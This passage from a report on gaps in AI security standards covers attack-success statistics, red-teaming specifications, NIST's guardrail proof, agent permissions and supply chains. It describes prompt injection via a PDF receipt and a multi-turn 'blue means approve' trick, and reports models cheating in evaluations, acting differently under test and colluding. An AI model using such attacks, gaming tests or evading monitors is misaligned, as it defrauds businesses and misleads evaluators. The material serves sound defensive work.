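*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposed a matrix of AI components against security objectives. This approach starts from what needs protection, which is an advantage over searching a catalogue of what committees have already written. The small matrix below uses three components and the three objectives that Bezombes and colleagues used. Each cell contains an example of something that could go wrong.

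| Component | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | An attacker works out whose records it contains | Data poisoning | An attacker deletes the dataset |
| Model weights | An attacker copies the weights | An attacker alters the weights to insert a back door | An attacker deletes the weights |
| Running system | Answers reveal private information | Hidden instructions change what the system does | Specially designed inputs slow the system down |

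An expert can then look in each of the nine cells for each of the five types of standard, which makes 45 places to check. Many will need nothing new. For example, ordinary backup procedures protect a dataset from deletion whether or not anyone trains a model on it. ETSI already has process requirements for hidden instructions that change a system's behaviour, but EN 304 223 contains no test or pass mark. Recording which types of standard exist and which are missing is more useful to a committee than marking the cell "partly covered".

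A matrix can only show gaps in the topics its rows and columns cover. If it leaves out the permissions of an AI agent (an AI system that acts through tools, accounts or other software), nobody will notice that a standard for them is missing. An attack can also cross several cells, as in the fraudulent refund example, where it passes from the PDF through the model to the payment system. Each component might meet its own standard while the combination remains unsafe.

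Gekker and colleagues, who also had experts rank priorities for the field, disclosed that three of them work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and auditing. More AI security standards could increase demand for its services. RAND, the research organisation where several of the others work, had independent reviewers look for signs of bias. This commercial interest is a reason to check which gaps the group emphasises, and other experts can do that by filling in the same matrix and comparing their answers.

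### Auditing a document line by line

The other methods give little attention to wording. An audit takes a single document and examines each provision for flaws that could leave a system exposed. Stevens and colleagues used this method in 2020 on three digital-security standards and found 148 issues. Madhavan and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, adapted it to three documents on AI:

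- NIST's AI Risk Management Framework
- the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator
- ALTAI, an EU checklist with which organisations can assess whether their AI is trustworthy

Five auditors with between 8 and 27 years of experience, none of them an author of the paper, independently read the documents and recorded every recommendation or policy that could compromise security if an organisation followed it as written. They then compared notes and discarded any concern they did not all agree on. Their agreement was high, at 0.84 to 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. However, people with similar training can agree because they make the same mistakes.

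The audit produced 136 concerns: 78 about NIST's framework, 30 about the ICO toolkit and 28 about ALTAI. (One table in the paper swaps the figures for NIST and ALTAI.) The auditors assigned each concern to one of four root causes:

- Under-defined processes accounted for 60 concerns. NIST, for example, leaves unclear how an organisation should retire systems from outside suppliers.
- Ambiguous specifications accounted for 33, such as NIST's undefined phrase "acceptable limits".
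- Data vulnerabilities accounted for 31. The ICO toolkit, for instance, suggests mapping how data flows through an organisation but does not require it.
- Unenforceable controls accounted for 12, including a recommendation for "regular tracking" with no frequency or method.

Four outside experts then rated a subset of the concerns as confirmed, plausible or rejected, and a concern needed the support of three of them to be kept. The subset was weighted towards the most serious concerns, and the survey took about 65 minutes on average. After this review the team excluded 12 concerns, nine of them about NIST's framework, but did not make clear whether the total of 136 includes them. Outside experts probably never checked most of the less serious concerns.

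Madhavan and colleagues next turned the auditors' judgements into numbers, giving each concern a probability from 1 (unlikely) to 5 (frequent) and a severity from 1 (negligible) to 4 (catastrophic). The concern's risk score, R, is the product of the two, so a likely (4) and critical (3) concern scores 12 out of a possible 20. The paper's metrics for a whole document build on these scores. Below, *n* is the number of concerns in the document, *n*ᶜ is the number with root cause *c*, and *h* is the number rated high or extremely high risk.

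- Risk Severity Index (RSI) = sum of all R ÷ *n*
- Root Cause Vulnerability Score (RCVS) of cause *c* = sum of R for cause *c* ÷ sum of all R
- Attack Vector Potential Index (AVPI) = sum, over all root causes, of (*n*ᶜ ÷ *n*) × RCVS of cause *c*
- Compliance-Security Gap Percentage (CSGP) = 100 × *h* ÷ *n*

| Metric | NIST framework | ICO toolkit | ALTAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSI | 10.54 | 10.10 | 9.21 |
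| Average RCVS | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| AVPI | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| CSGP | 69.23% | 80.00% | 75.00% |

The best-known result is that NIST's framework leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed. That figure is the share of the auditors' 78 concerns that they rated high or extremely high. Nobody had to check whether another part of the framework dealt with those concerns, so the figure does not mean that NIST ignores about two-thirds of the risks to AI systems.

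The arithmetic is also inconsistent. A figure of 69.23% corresponds to 54 of 78 concerns, but the paper's breakdown lists 19 as extremely high risk and 30 as high, a total of 49, or 62.8%. Elsewhere Madhavan and colleagues give NIST's percentage as 56.41%. The same breakdown gives 63.3% for the ICO toolkit and 60.7% for ALTAI, so the three documents are almost level and the ICO toolkit's apparent lead disappears. One possible cause is that the paper has two rules for rating risk. A likely concern of moderate severity counts as high under the rule given with the formulas, but as medium under the risk matrix in the appendix.

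Two of the other metrics don't measure what their names suggest. Within any document, the RCVS values of the root causes add up to 1, so their average depends only on the number of root causes, not on how vulnerable the document is. The average is always 0.25 for a document with four root causes and 0.33 for one with three, such as ALTAI.

The AVPI mostly reflects how concentrated a document's concerns are in a few root causes. ALTAI scores highest because 19 of its 28 concerns have the same root cause. Squaring each cause's share of the concerns and adding the results reproduces the published values of 0.51 for ALTAI, 0.29 for NIST and 0.30 for the ICO toolkit, and this calculation uses no information about attacks. If auditors found twice as many concerns of every kind in a document, with the same risk scores, its AVPI would not change.

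The RSI is more meaningful because it is the average risk score. But the three documents' scores differ by little more than one point out of 20, and each score depends on the auditors' estimates of probability and severity.

A larger problem with drawing conclusions about AI security standards from this audit is that none of the three documents is a technical security standard. The ICO wrote its toolkit to protect personal data, ALTAI is an ethics checklist, and NIST's framework covers AI risks of every kind. Madhavan and colleagues acknowledged this and said that the documents had not failed at their original purpose, but argued that many organisations use them as security guides anyway. That is a reasonable warning to those organisations, but the audit did not measure how many there are or whether following the documents had made any of them less secure. The paper's example incidents do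 not provide this evidence either. One is a leak of customer data at the internet company Cloudflare in 2017, six years before NIST published its framework.

The method can also miss subjects that a document leaves out. Auditors looked for provisions that could cause harm, so a document that never mentioned model theft might attract fewer concerns than one that discussed it vaguely. A short list of concerns could reflect good drafting or a narrow scope. An audit works better together with a matrix, which can reveal these omissions.

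Madhavan and colleagues' percentages therefore cannot be applied to EN 304 223 or ISO/IEC 27090, which they did not audit. Their root-cause categories are more transferable. An auditor could fairly describe ETSI's requirement for "proportionate" protection of training data as an ambiguous specification, and its advice to analyse logs as an under-defined process. The requirement to withstand adversarial attacks would probably be classed as ambiguous too, but it also lacks a test and a pass mark, which clearer wording alone would not supply.

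## Missing test methods, metrics and pass marks

EN 304 223 requires developers to test an AI system before release and requires the system to withstand adversarial attacks. One developer could type ten well-known attacks into a chatbot, see them all fail and record a pass, while another could hire specialists for a month. The standard gives an assessor no clear grounds for rejecting either test, and ETSI does not seem to have published TS 104 216, its planned guidance on evaluation.

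### What testers have to settle in advance

An assessor can check the result of a security test only if the testers have settled four things beforehand:

- the attack set, meaning the attacks they will try or the rules for devising them
- the attempt budget, which can be a number of tries or an amount of time, money or computing power
- the success criterion, meaning what counts as a successful attack
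- the pass mark, meaning the highest success rate that is acceptable

For the online retailer's refund assistant, an attack set of hostile customer messages would miss instructions hidden in a PDF receipt. The success criterion matters as much as the attack set. One laboratory might count an attack as successful when the assistant agrees to a refund, and another only when money leaves the retailer's account. If the payment system rejects half of the refunds the assistant requests, the first laboratory would report twice the success rate of the second from the same test.

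Scoring can also introduce errors. Laboratories often have a second language model grade the replies, because people would take too long to read thousands of them. Suppose 1% of attacks succeed, and the grader identifies all of these but also marks 2% of the failed attacks as successes. The laboratory would report a success rate of about 3%, and about two-thirds of the successes it counted would be mistakes. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends checking such graders against human judgements on a representative sample. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the UK and the United States.

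### The arithmetic of attack success rates

The usual metric is the attack success rate, the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. A low rate can understate the risk from an attacker who tries repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success if *p* = 1% | Chance of at least one success if *p* = 0.1% |
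|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 39.4% |

Two laboratories could publish attack success rates of 1% and 63% for the same assistant because one counts single attempts and the other counts how often an attacker succeeds at least once in 100 attempts. An attacker with a script can make 100 attempts quickly.

When all *n* attempts in a test fail, the attack success rate *p* may still be above zero. Its 95% upper bound is the value for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly 3 ÷ *n*. For 300 attempts this is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, the laboratory would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing 300 failures in a row. On this evidence, a retailer that faces 10,000 attempts a year could not rule out about 100 fraudulent refunds. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success, and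 lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million.

Two honest laboratories can therefore report opposite results. If attacks on an assistant succeed 1% of the time, a laboratory that makes 50 attempts has a 61% chance of reporting that every attack failed. A laboratory that makes 500 attempts will almost certainly see at least one success, and probably about five. Even if both laboratories make 100 attempts and treat any success as a failed test, there is a 46% chance that they will disagree on whether the assistant passed.

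The full numbers show that the two results are compatible. No successes in 50 attempts gives an upper bound of 5.8% on the success rate, and five in 500 gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.3% to 2.3%. The two tests may still have measured different things. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warned that different providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, and it recommends recording the provider, the settings and whether the model's safeguards were on.

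A pass mark also has to allow for chance. Under a rule of "no success in 300 attempts", a product with a true rate of 0.1% would fail about 26% of the time, even though that rate is a tenth of the 1% level the rule is meant to establish. A product with a true rate of 1% would pass about 5% of the time. If its supplier could repeat the test and publish only the best result, the product would be more likely than not to pass within 14 tries, so a standard would need to make suppliers disclose every run.

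### Attackers who adapt

These calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier results. Testers can violate this assumption by sending one blocked prompt 300 times. The 300 failures then provide little more evidence than one, and the 1% bound does not apply to other prompts.

Attackers learn from failed attempts, so their chance of success does not stay constant. If an attacker's chance starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point after each failure, because each refusal reveals something about the filter, they will succeed within 20 attempts about 90% of the time. If the chance stayed at 1%, they would succeed 18% of the time.

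Averages can also hide a single very effective attack. If a laboratory tries 100 prompts three times each, and one works every time while the others never do, the success rate is 1%. But an attacker who finds that prompt can use it repeatedly and pass it on to others. In February 2026 AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, introduced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its restrictions, and a universal one works across many different requests. For risk assessment, the international network suggests using worst-case statistics rather than averages.

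The right attempt budget also changes as attackers get better tools, so a budget that represented a determined criminal in 2024 may now represent an amateur. AISI and the security company Irregular found that AI models completed more hacking tasks when evaluators gave them larger computing budgets. This finding concerns AI as an attacker rather than as a target, but people attacking AI systems can use such models too.

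### Published methods for robustness and data quality

ISO/IEC's most developed test methods are those for small changes to an input. Its 24029 series covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks, the kind of model behind both image classifiers and chatbots. A robust network maintains its performance when its input changes slightly, for instance when an X-ray is a little darker than usual or an attacker has altered a few pixels.

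Part 1 of the series, *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC, 2021), is a technical report that gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) explains how to select and apply formal methods, which are used to prove that a network has a particular property. Part 3, on statistical methods, is still a draft, and voting on it closed on 28 April 2026.

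For software that reads X-rays, one property to prove is that small changes to an image do not change the diagnosis. Let *f*(*x*) be the software's diagnosis for an X-ray *x*, and let ε be the largest change allowed to any pixel. The software is robust at *x* if *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every image *x*′ in which no pixel differs from *x* by more than ε. One formal technique, abstract interpretation, follows whole ranges of pixel values through the network instead of one image at a time. If it shows that the diagnosis cannot change anywhere within those ranges, the proof covers every permitted alteration, and testers do not have to decide how many to try.

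But the proof holds only for that X-ray and that ε, so it doesn't cover an attacker who changes the pixels more or rotates the image. Proofs also become harder as networks grow, because the calculated ranges tend to become too wide to rule anything out.

Statistical methods can explore far more variations by sampling them. In its draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC described the two approaches as complementary. However, attackers do not choose variations at random. A network might give the right diagnosis for 99.99% of random noise patterns and still fail on one that an attacker has calculated.

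The series fits language models poorly because nobody has agreed how to measure a small change in meaning. Adding "do not" to "refund this order" reverses the instruction, while translating all of it into French may leave its meaning unchanged. An instruction hidden in a PDF is also not a slight variation on a genuine receipt. Testers cannot just check whether a chatbot's output stayed the same, because it can give many acceptable answers. The examples in ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3 are data from sensors and real-world perception. These are much closer to the devices for which Mavroyiannos and colleagues chose the first two parts. The published scopes of Parts 2 and 3 cover how to select, apply and manage methods, but do not mention a level that a network must reach.

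ETSI has taken a different approach with data. Its technical report TR 104 180 defines 18 metrics of data quality, with formulas, as Markovic (2026), in *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI*, reported. The metrics fall into four groups:

- basic quality, such as completeness, accuracy, consistency and freedom from duplicates
- usability, including whether the data is up to date and whether users can trace it to its source
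- fairness between groups of people
- privacy, including whether someone could identify individuals

The report applies the metrics to sensor readings from aircraft engines and to a US census dataset. The engine data scored well. In the census data, about 31% of men but only 11% of women were high earners, a ratio of 2.8 that the report treats as a warning sign of bias. Age, race, sex and country together were enough to single out some individuals, and the dataset held personal information in plain text.

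A metric still needs interpretation. The gap in earnings may be accurate for the people surveyed but could still lead a model to treat women unfairly. For security, a bigger limitation is that a poisoned dataset could get good scores, because a competent attacker can supply records that are complete, up to date and free of duplicates. Tracing data to its source is more useful, because it lets a developer find and remove everything from a source that turns out to be malicious.

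Even so, the ETSI report has features that tests for prompt injection generally lack. It includes formulas and a trial on public data, and the group behind it built an open-source tool that scores any dataset. Two laboratories using the tool on the same data should get the same result. But the ETSI document is only a technical report, so a supplier cannot conform to it or fail it.

### What a red-teaming specification could contain

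In red teaming, people or programs act as attackers to find weaknesses before real attackers do. Gekker and colleagues proposed specifications for "rigorous, adversary-calibrated" red teaming of AI systems and their supporting infrastructure. Their experts ranked this second for cost-effectiveness but did not place it among their ten most important priorities. The ranking calls for some caution because researchers from Irregular, which sells red teaming, helped design the interviews and workshop behind it.

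"Adversary-calibrated" presumably means that testers get roughly the same time, skill and access as the attacker the system is supposed to resist. The table uses illustrative figures to show what this could mean for the refund assistant.

| Element | Possible entry for the refund assistant |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Someone with an ordinary customer account and no inside knowledge |
| System | The version on sale, with its safeguards on and a test copy of the payment system |
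| Prepared attacks | 3,000 different attacks, drawn at random from an unpublished collection |
| Adaptive attacks | Two specialists, who work for five days and change tactics as they learn |
| Success criterion | The payment system issues a refund for an order that nobody placed |
| Pass mark | No success among the prepared attacks, and no adaptive attack that yields more than 20 euros |
| Retest | After any change to the model, its instructions or its permissions, and at least every six months |

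If all 3,000 prepared attacks fail, the upper bound on the success rate is about 0.1%, but only for attacks like those in the collection. The five days of adaptive attacks are meant to catch what the collection misses. They give no such bound, and their value depends heavily on who the specialists are, so a standard would probably have to set requirements for the specialists' competence as well.

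Standards are published documents, so if one printed the collection of attacks, developers could train their models to refuse exactly those and learn little about the rest. The international network gives a similar warning about capability tests and suggests keeping questions or answers private. But a supplier that fails a secret test cannot easily challenge it. A standard could instead specify how laboratories build, check and renew a collection, without listing the attacks. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's AI Safety Institute has argued for a comparable compromise, in which evaluators would disclose a test's purpose and method but withhold sensitive details such as what they had learned about jailbreaks.

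How much access assessors should have is also unsettled. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features standard in older industries, such as independent auditors who draw extensively on non-public information. It proposed four assurance levels, from a time-limited system audit to continuous verification that can withstand deception by the company. A common scale of this kind would show buyers how deep an assessment went, but it would not supply the missing pass mark, since a thorough audit can still find a weak product.

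### NIST's proof and one-off certificates

Testers try only a tiny share of possible attacks, however good the specification. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev examined whether any fixed set of guardrails (the policies, filters and monitoring that keep an AI system within its owner's rules) could cover every possible attack. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026, and NIST announced the proof in a news release on 9 June.

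Vassilev adapted a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, by which no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth. He represented the guardrails as a checker, *C*(*T*, *p*), which returns 1 only if the statement *T* is true and *p* is a proof of it that the checker can verify. The theorem is that for any such checker there is a true statement *T* about prohibited prompts for which *C*(*T*, *p*) ≠ 1, whatever the proof *p*. The argument has four steps:

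1. There are infinitely many prohibited prompts. If there were a longest one, an attacker could put a harmless sentence about the weather in front of it and get a longer one.
2. Choose a number *n*. Only finitely many programs are *n* bits long or shorter, and each outputs at most one prompt. So for infinitely many prohibited prompts, every program that outputs the prompt is longer than *n* bits.
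3. Now write a program that searches through all prohibited prompts and all proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker verifies this fact. The program needs only about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*, plus a fixed number for the rest. If *n* is a million, storing it takes about 20 bits, so for large *n* the whole program is much shorter than *n*.
4. If the search ever succeeded, this short program would output a prompt that no short program can output. That is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the fact for any prompt, even though it is true for infinitely many.

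The main version of the proof assumes unlimited computing power and prompts of unlimited length. A second version covers real systems, which accept only a limited amount of text, and assumes that they have far fewer guardrails than there are potentially adversarial prompts. Testing every prompt that fits is possible in principle but impractical, because there are about 3 × 10¹⁴¹ strings of just 100 lower-case letters. The second proof is also weaker, because in one of its two cases the statement is false and the checker is right not to verify it.

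Vassilev concluded that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, and NIST announced the result in those terms. This conclusion goes further than the formal argument, in which the checker cannot verify a fact about the length of programs that output a prompt. A filter can block a prompt without knowing that fact. For example, a filter that blocked every prompt would stop every attack, although it would make the product unusable.

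Vassilev's informal argument is more persuasive. Guardrails depend on interpreting language, and language is ambiguous. A request to explain how people break the encryption that banks use could come from a historian, a student or a thief. Attackers can also disguise what they want with poetry, role play or pictures drawn with text characters. Vassilev cited experiments from 2025 in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

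The theorem makes little practical difference to certification. No finite test can support a certificate that a chatbot resists all prompt attacks. A certificate could still record that a particular version resisted 3,000 specified attacks in October 2026, because the proof doesn't estimate how common successful prompts are or how much effort it takes to find one. But the certificate would start to lose value as soon as the supplier changed the model or attackers found a new technique.

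NIST recommends constant red teaming, continuous updates to guardrails, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. This suggests a more useful pass mark than zero successes, which is that a successful attack should cost more than it earns. If an attempt on the refund assistant costs 10 cents and succeeds 1% of the time, each fraudulent refund costs the attacker 10 euros on average. With automatic refunds capped at 20 euros, the attack can be profitable. At a success rate of 0.1%, the average cost rises to 100 euros and the attack loses money.

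This calculation again assumes that attempts are independent. Once an attacker has found a reliable prompt, they can repeat it with almost no effort, so the retailer also has to detect and block it quickly. The cap itself should be a limit in the payment system's code rather than an instruction to the assistant, because ordinary software testing can check such a limit and no prompt can override it.

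### Whether the science is ready for standards

In July 2024 the Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* described the metrology (measurement science) of AI safety as "still relatively immature". The forum is an industry body whose members might prefer not to face binding tests, but government evaluators also have doubts. In October 2026 AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* warned that AI progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk. The institute wants to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, and is not seeking to make requirements compulsory for developers.

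Research on several parts of AI security is thin, too. The UK government asked Lancaster University to look for gaps, and its researchers used data-driven techniques to identify more than 9,100 sources in the peer-reviewed literature since 2020. Lancaster University's *Lancaster researchers identify 'blind spots' in AI security research* lists five areas that need more work:

- ways to verify the integrity of the data that AI systems use
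- the security of the infrastructure behind generative and agentic AI
- risks that end-users cause or face, for example by relying on false or malicious output
- the origin of third-party models and how their developers trained them
- the safe disposal of models

The researchers also described AI agents as an emerging threat with significant research gaps. Practitioners may know more about a subject than academics have published, because academics may neglect subjects that practitioners consider routine. A review of peer-reviewed work also leaves out much of what companies and government institutes learn from their own tests.

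ETSI's EN 304 223 already has firm requirements on disposal and the supply chain, even though research in these areas is still catching up. That is reasonable for a process standard, because a company can delete a model's files and keep a record without new science. Proving that nobody can recover the training data from another model built on the same files is a research problem, and a committee that set a test for it today would be guessing.

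Researchers are still working on weaknesses in the tests. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations in 2026. A model might cheat by looking up the answer or exploiting a flaw in the test instead of solving the task. Models may also behave differently when something in the input suggests a test, and evaluators cannot yet reliably measure this if the model does not mention it. A chatbot that resists attacks in a laboratory might therefore be less careful with customers.

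However, laboratories can report how many attempts they made without waiting for the science to mature. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has already agreed guidance on much of this record-keeping. It recommends running several trials of each item, reporting confidence intervals or similar measures of uncertainty, documenting how results were scored and combined, and keeping full logs. It also recommends tuning a test on one set of items and reporting results from another, so that evaluators do not inflate a model's results by adjusting the test to it. A standards committee could turn these recommendations into requirements for security test reports fairly quickly.

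The guidance has a large gap on security, however. It covers automated tests of what models can do, but excludes red teaming, most of the problems specific to testing agents, and the interpretation of results. Agreement among ten members on how to run a capability test is only weak evidence that they could agree on how to attack a chatbot, let alone on how many successful attacks should count as a failure. AISI says the network plans further guidance, with particular attention to agents.

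Committees therefore have good reason to wait before setting a general pass mark, but little reason to delay a reporting standard. NIST similarly sorts subjects into tiers by their readiness for standardisation. If committees waited for everything to mature, buyers would meanwhile have to rely on whichever tests each supplier chose. If laboratories reported attempts, budgets and success criteria in the same way, their results would also give committees the evidence they lack for setting pass marks. Committees could perhaps start with uses such as refunds, where a company can work out how much a failure costs.

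## Missing requirements for agents, supply chains and model weights

Even with better tests, the retailer would still need to know which accounts its refund assistant may log in to, where its model came from, and whom to warn if the assistant starts refunding the wrong people. Standards cover these questions only in part.

Much of the recent work comes from the United States, where the official terms have changed. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI". An "SI agent" in a NIST document from October 2026 is therefore an AI agent, and anyone who searches only for "AI agent" may miss the latest guidance.

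### Identity and permissions for agents

People often give an agent their own username and password because that is the quickest way to get it working. The company's records then show that an employee approved a payment when the agent did. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes this and several other habits that identity specialists have fought for decades. Developers give agents long-lived access keys, and anyone who finds one in a log or configuration file can use it. They also grant broad permissions, although an agent may try many routes to its goal and delete a whole dataset along the way.

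ETSI requires that an AI system get only the permissions it needs, but does not specify the technical means. General identity standards supply many of these means. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password, and SPIFFE gives each piece of software its own identity. DPoP makes stolen access tokens much less useful. The agent signs every request with a private key, and the server checks the signature against the public key linked to the token, so a thief who copies the token would also need the private key to use it.

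According to NIST, existing methods can handle many uses of agents, so part of the problem is that companies don't apply the standards already available. Other parts of the problem are less settled.

| Problem | What exists | What is still developing |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a company's own agents | SPIFFE, OAuth 2.0 | WIMSE, for software that works across several systems |
| Stolen access tokens | Short-lived tokens, DPoP | NIST's draft guidance on managing tokens |
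| Narrow permissions | Rich Authorization Requests, which can specify a single action | Transaction Tokens, which pass permissions along a chain of agents |
| Consumers' own agents | Little that a shop can rely on | Early work by the FIDO Alliance on credentials tied to a user |
| Human approval of an agent's actions | Advice from the makers of protocols and models | Possibly no standard at all |

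A standard that required a person to approve every action an agent takes could make a system less secure, because users who are asked for permission every few minutes get used to clicking "allow" without reading. Attackers already exploit the same habit by sending people login requests until they accept one.

Permissions are harder still to control in chains of agents. If the refund assistant asks a second agent to check delivery records, it should pass on only those of its own permissions that the second agent needs. Transaction Tokens are meant to help with this. But limits on amounts need extra care. An assistant that may refund up to 20 euros on an order could pass that limit to ten helpers, which could then refund 200 euros in total on the same order without any of them exceeding its own permission. An interface standard for delegation would have to make all of them draw on one shared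 limit.

A commenter on NIST's post raised a related objection. A system grants authority at one moment, but the agent may later switch tools, bring in another agent or pursue the same goal in a different way. Even if every permission is valid, the work can drift from what the user intended. Identity standards alone cannot fix this, because they record who may take an action but not the purpose for which it was authorised.

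For agents that communicate with one another, the most concrete guidance is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The NSA is the US signals intelligence agency and CISA the US civilian cybersecurity agency. Their ten voluntary practices are aimed mainly at organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They advise these organisations to:

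- restrict communication between agents to intended channels
- use computing infrastructure once and then discard it, where possible
- limit network access, ideally to a list of approved addresses, and route it through a monitored gateway
- build ways to stop an agent quickly
- assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in how a system is set up

An assessor can check most of these by inspection. Checking whether two agents are coordinating through a channel they are allowed to use, such as a shared document, is much harder and would require a measurement standard. Gekker and colleagues listed collusion between agents among the emerging risks that AI security standards should address, and argued that organisations have no common basis for deciding what "secure" means for an agent.

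### What NIST has delivered on agents

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out three lines of work: supporting industry-led standards, supporting open-source protocols, and researching agent security and identity. It promised research, guidelines and other deliverables "in the months ahead". According to *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST will analyse gaps and write voluntary guidelines to inform the standards that industry develops.

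The initiative began with a request for information on agent security and a concept paper on agent identity. The concept paper, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), contains basic questions, such as how AI agents differ from other software agents and how a company might identify them. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, wrote in a submission to NIST that the identity systems organisations have installed do not match what users and agents expect of them.

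Several publications followed, some of them from related NIST projects:

- In August NIST published its post on familiar mistakes with identity, and in October a second one, Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.
- In October it issued the practices on incidents with the NSA and CISA.
- On 9 November it released a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that concentrates on agents. NIST (2026) is accepting comments until 18 December and intends the taxonomy to give other standards a common language.

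The taxonomy is foundational and the practices are voluntary process guidance. The more demanding part is still to come. In November NIST was still planning its project to demonstrate agent identity in practice. In *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), NIST planned five volumes of control overlays, with agents last, and expected to finalise the series in 2027. Drafts of the first two were due by the end of June 2026, but NIST had apparently published neither by 20 October, so the agent volume could be late too.

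Industry has produced guidance faster. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) reached version 1.0 on 20 March, a month after NIST launched its initiative. Companies that need advice now can use it, but others are free to follow different guidance, and their agents may be unable to recognise one another's credentials.

### Standards for an agent's working memory

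Permissions limit what an agent can reach, but how it uses them depends partly on its working memory, which is all the text the model is processing, including the conversation so far and any documents it has retrieved. Gekker and colleagues proposed standards for detecting attacks that use this memory, including prompt injections spread over several messages and attempts to extract data by manipulating it.

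A filter that reads one message at a time can miss an attack spread across several messages. For example, a customer might ask a refund assistant in message 5 to remember that "blue" means "approve", then ask for a "blue" refund in message 60. Neither message looks alarming alone. A filter that examines a sliding window of recent messages can catch the combination only if the window covers at least 56 messages. If it rereads the window whenever a message arrives, it has to process up to 56 messages each time, and the customer may have to wait.

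The proposal would have standards specify:

- what a monitor has to detect
- how much delay is acceptable in a live system
- how evaluators should test it, including with windows of different lengths
- a taxonomy of attacks that unfold over several turns

The missing requirements cover foundational, measurement and performance standards. A limit on false alarms would matter as much as the detection rate, and Gekker and colleagues wanted monitoring standards in general to include one. If a shop's AI assistant handles 20,000 harmless messages a day, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of them would raise 200 false alarms daily, and staff would soon start to ignore them.

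An attacker who knew any window length set by a standard could leave a longer gap between the two messages, so testers would have to vary the gap. Developers could have the assistant summarise or discard old messages, although a summary could keep the malicious instruction and lose the clue that it came from a customer. For now the working-memory standard is only a proposed project, so a refund cap in the payment system remains the safer protection.

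### Where models and data come from

A company that uses AI depends on suppliers it may never have heard of. In December 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package called "torchtriton" to a public software repository. The package imitated a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, and stole data from developers' machines. An attacker can also publish a poisoned model under a name that resembles a trusted one, or plant a back door in data that others use to adapt models.

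*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined how well organisations understand such dependencies. For the paper, Plexal, a British innovation company, and GCSCC, a cybersecurity research centre at the University of Oxford, surveyed 18 people from 13 organisations and held a workshop in September 2025. Of the respondents, 78% said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain, and 28% had changed vendors because of problems with trust or compliance.

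The sample is very small. The percentages correspond to 14 and 5 of the 18 people, so organisations with several respondents probably counted more than once. Even for a random sample of 18, the 95% interval for the first figure would run from about 55% to 91%, and this sample was not random. The organisations included Microsoft, Cisco, BAE Systems and the Alan Turing Institute, which probably know more about their suppliers than an ordinary retailer does. If even such organisations struggle, the problem is likely to be common, but the survey cannot measure how common it is.

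The study divides the supply chain into five layers: hardware; computing infrastructure; the AI core of data, algorithms and models; deployment; and the connections to users and other software. It is more useful on how the layers depend on each other. For example, a company that uses a model through an outside provider's API may be unable to see what data the model was trained on or how the provider maintains it. Plexal and GCSCC found that organisations also have trouble obtaining assurance from service providers because metrics and standards for assurance are lacking.

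Research on openly available AI does not yet fill the gap. A UK review of open-source AI screened 14,561 records and included only 43. Reviews that start with a broad search normally exclude most records, but 43 sources are a thin basis for requirements that would apply to thousands of models.

EN 304 223 requires developers to record where public training data came from, but does not specify the form in which they should pass this information on. They could use an AI bill of materials. The Plexal and GCSCC paper recommends such bills of materials in its case studies of back doors and poisoned models, to make the supply chain more transparent.

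For the refund assistant, a useful bill of materials would include:

- the base model, its version and its supplier
- the datasets used to train and adapt it, with their sources
- the software libraries and outside services it depends on
- a cryptographic hash of each file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file
- the model from which each adapted model descends

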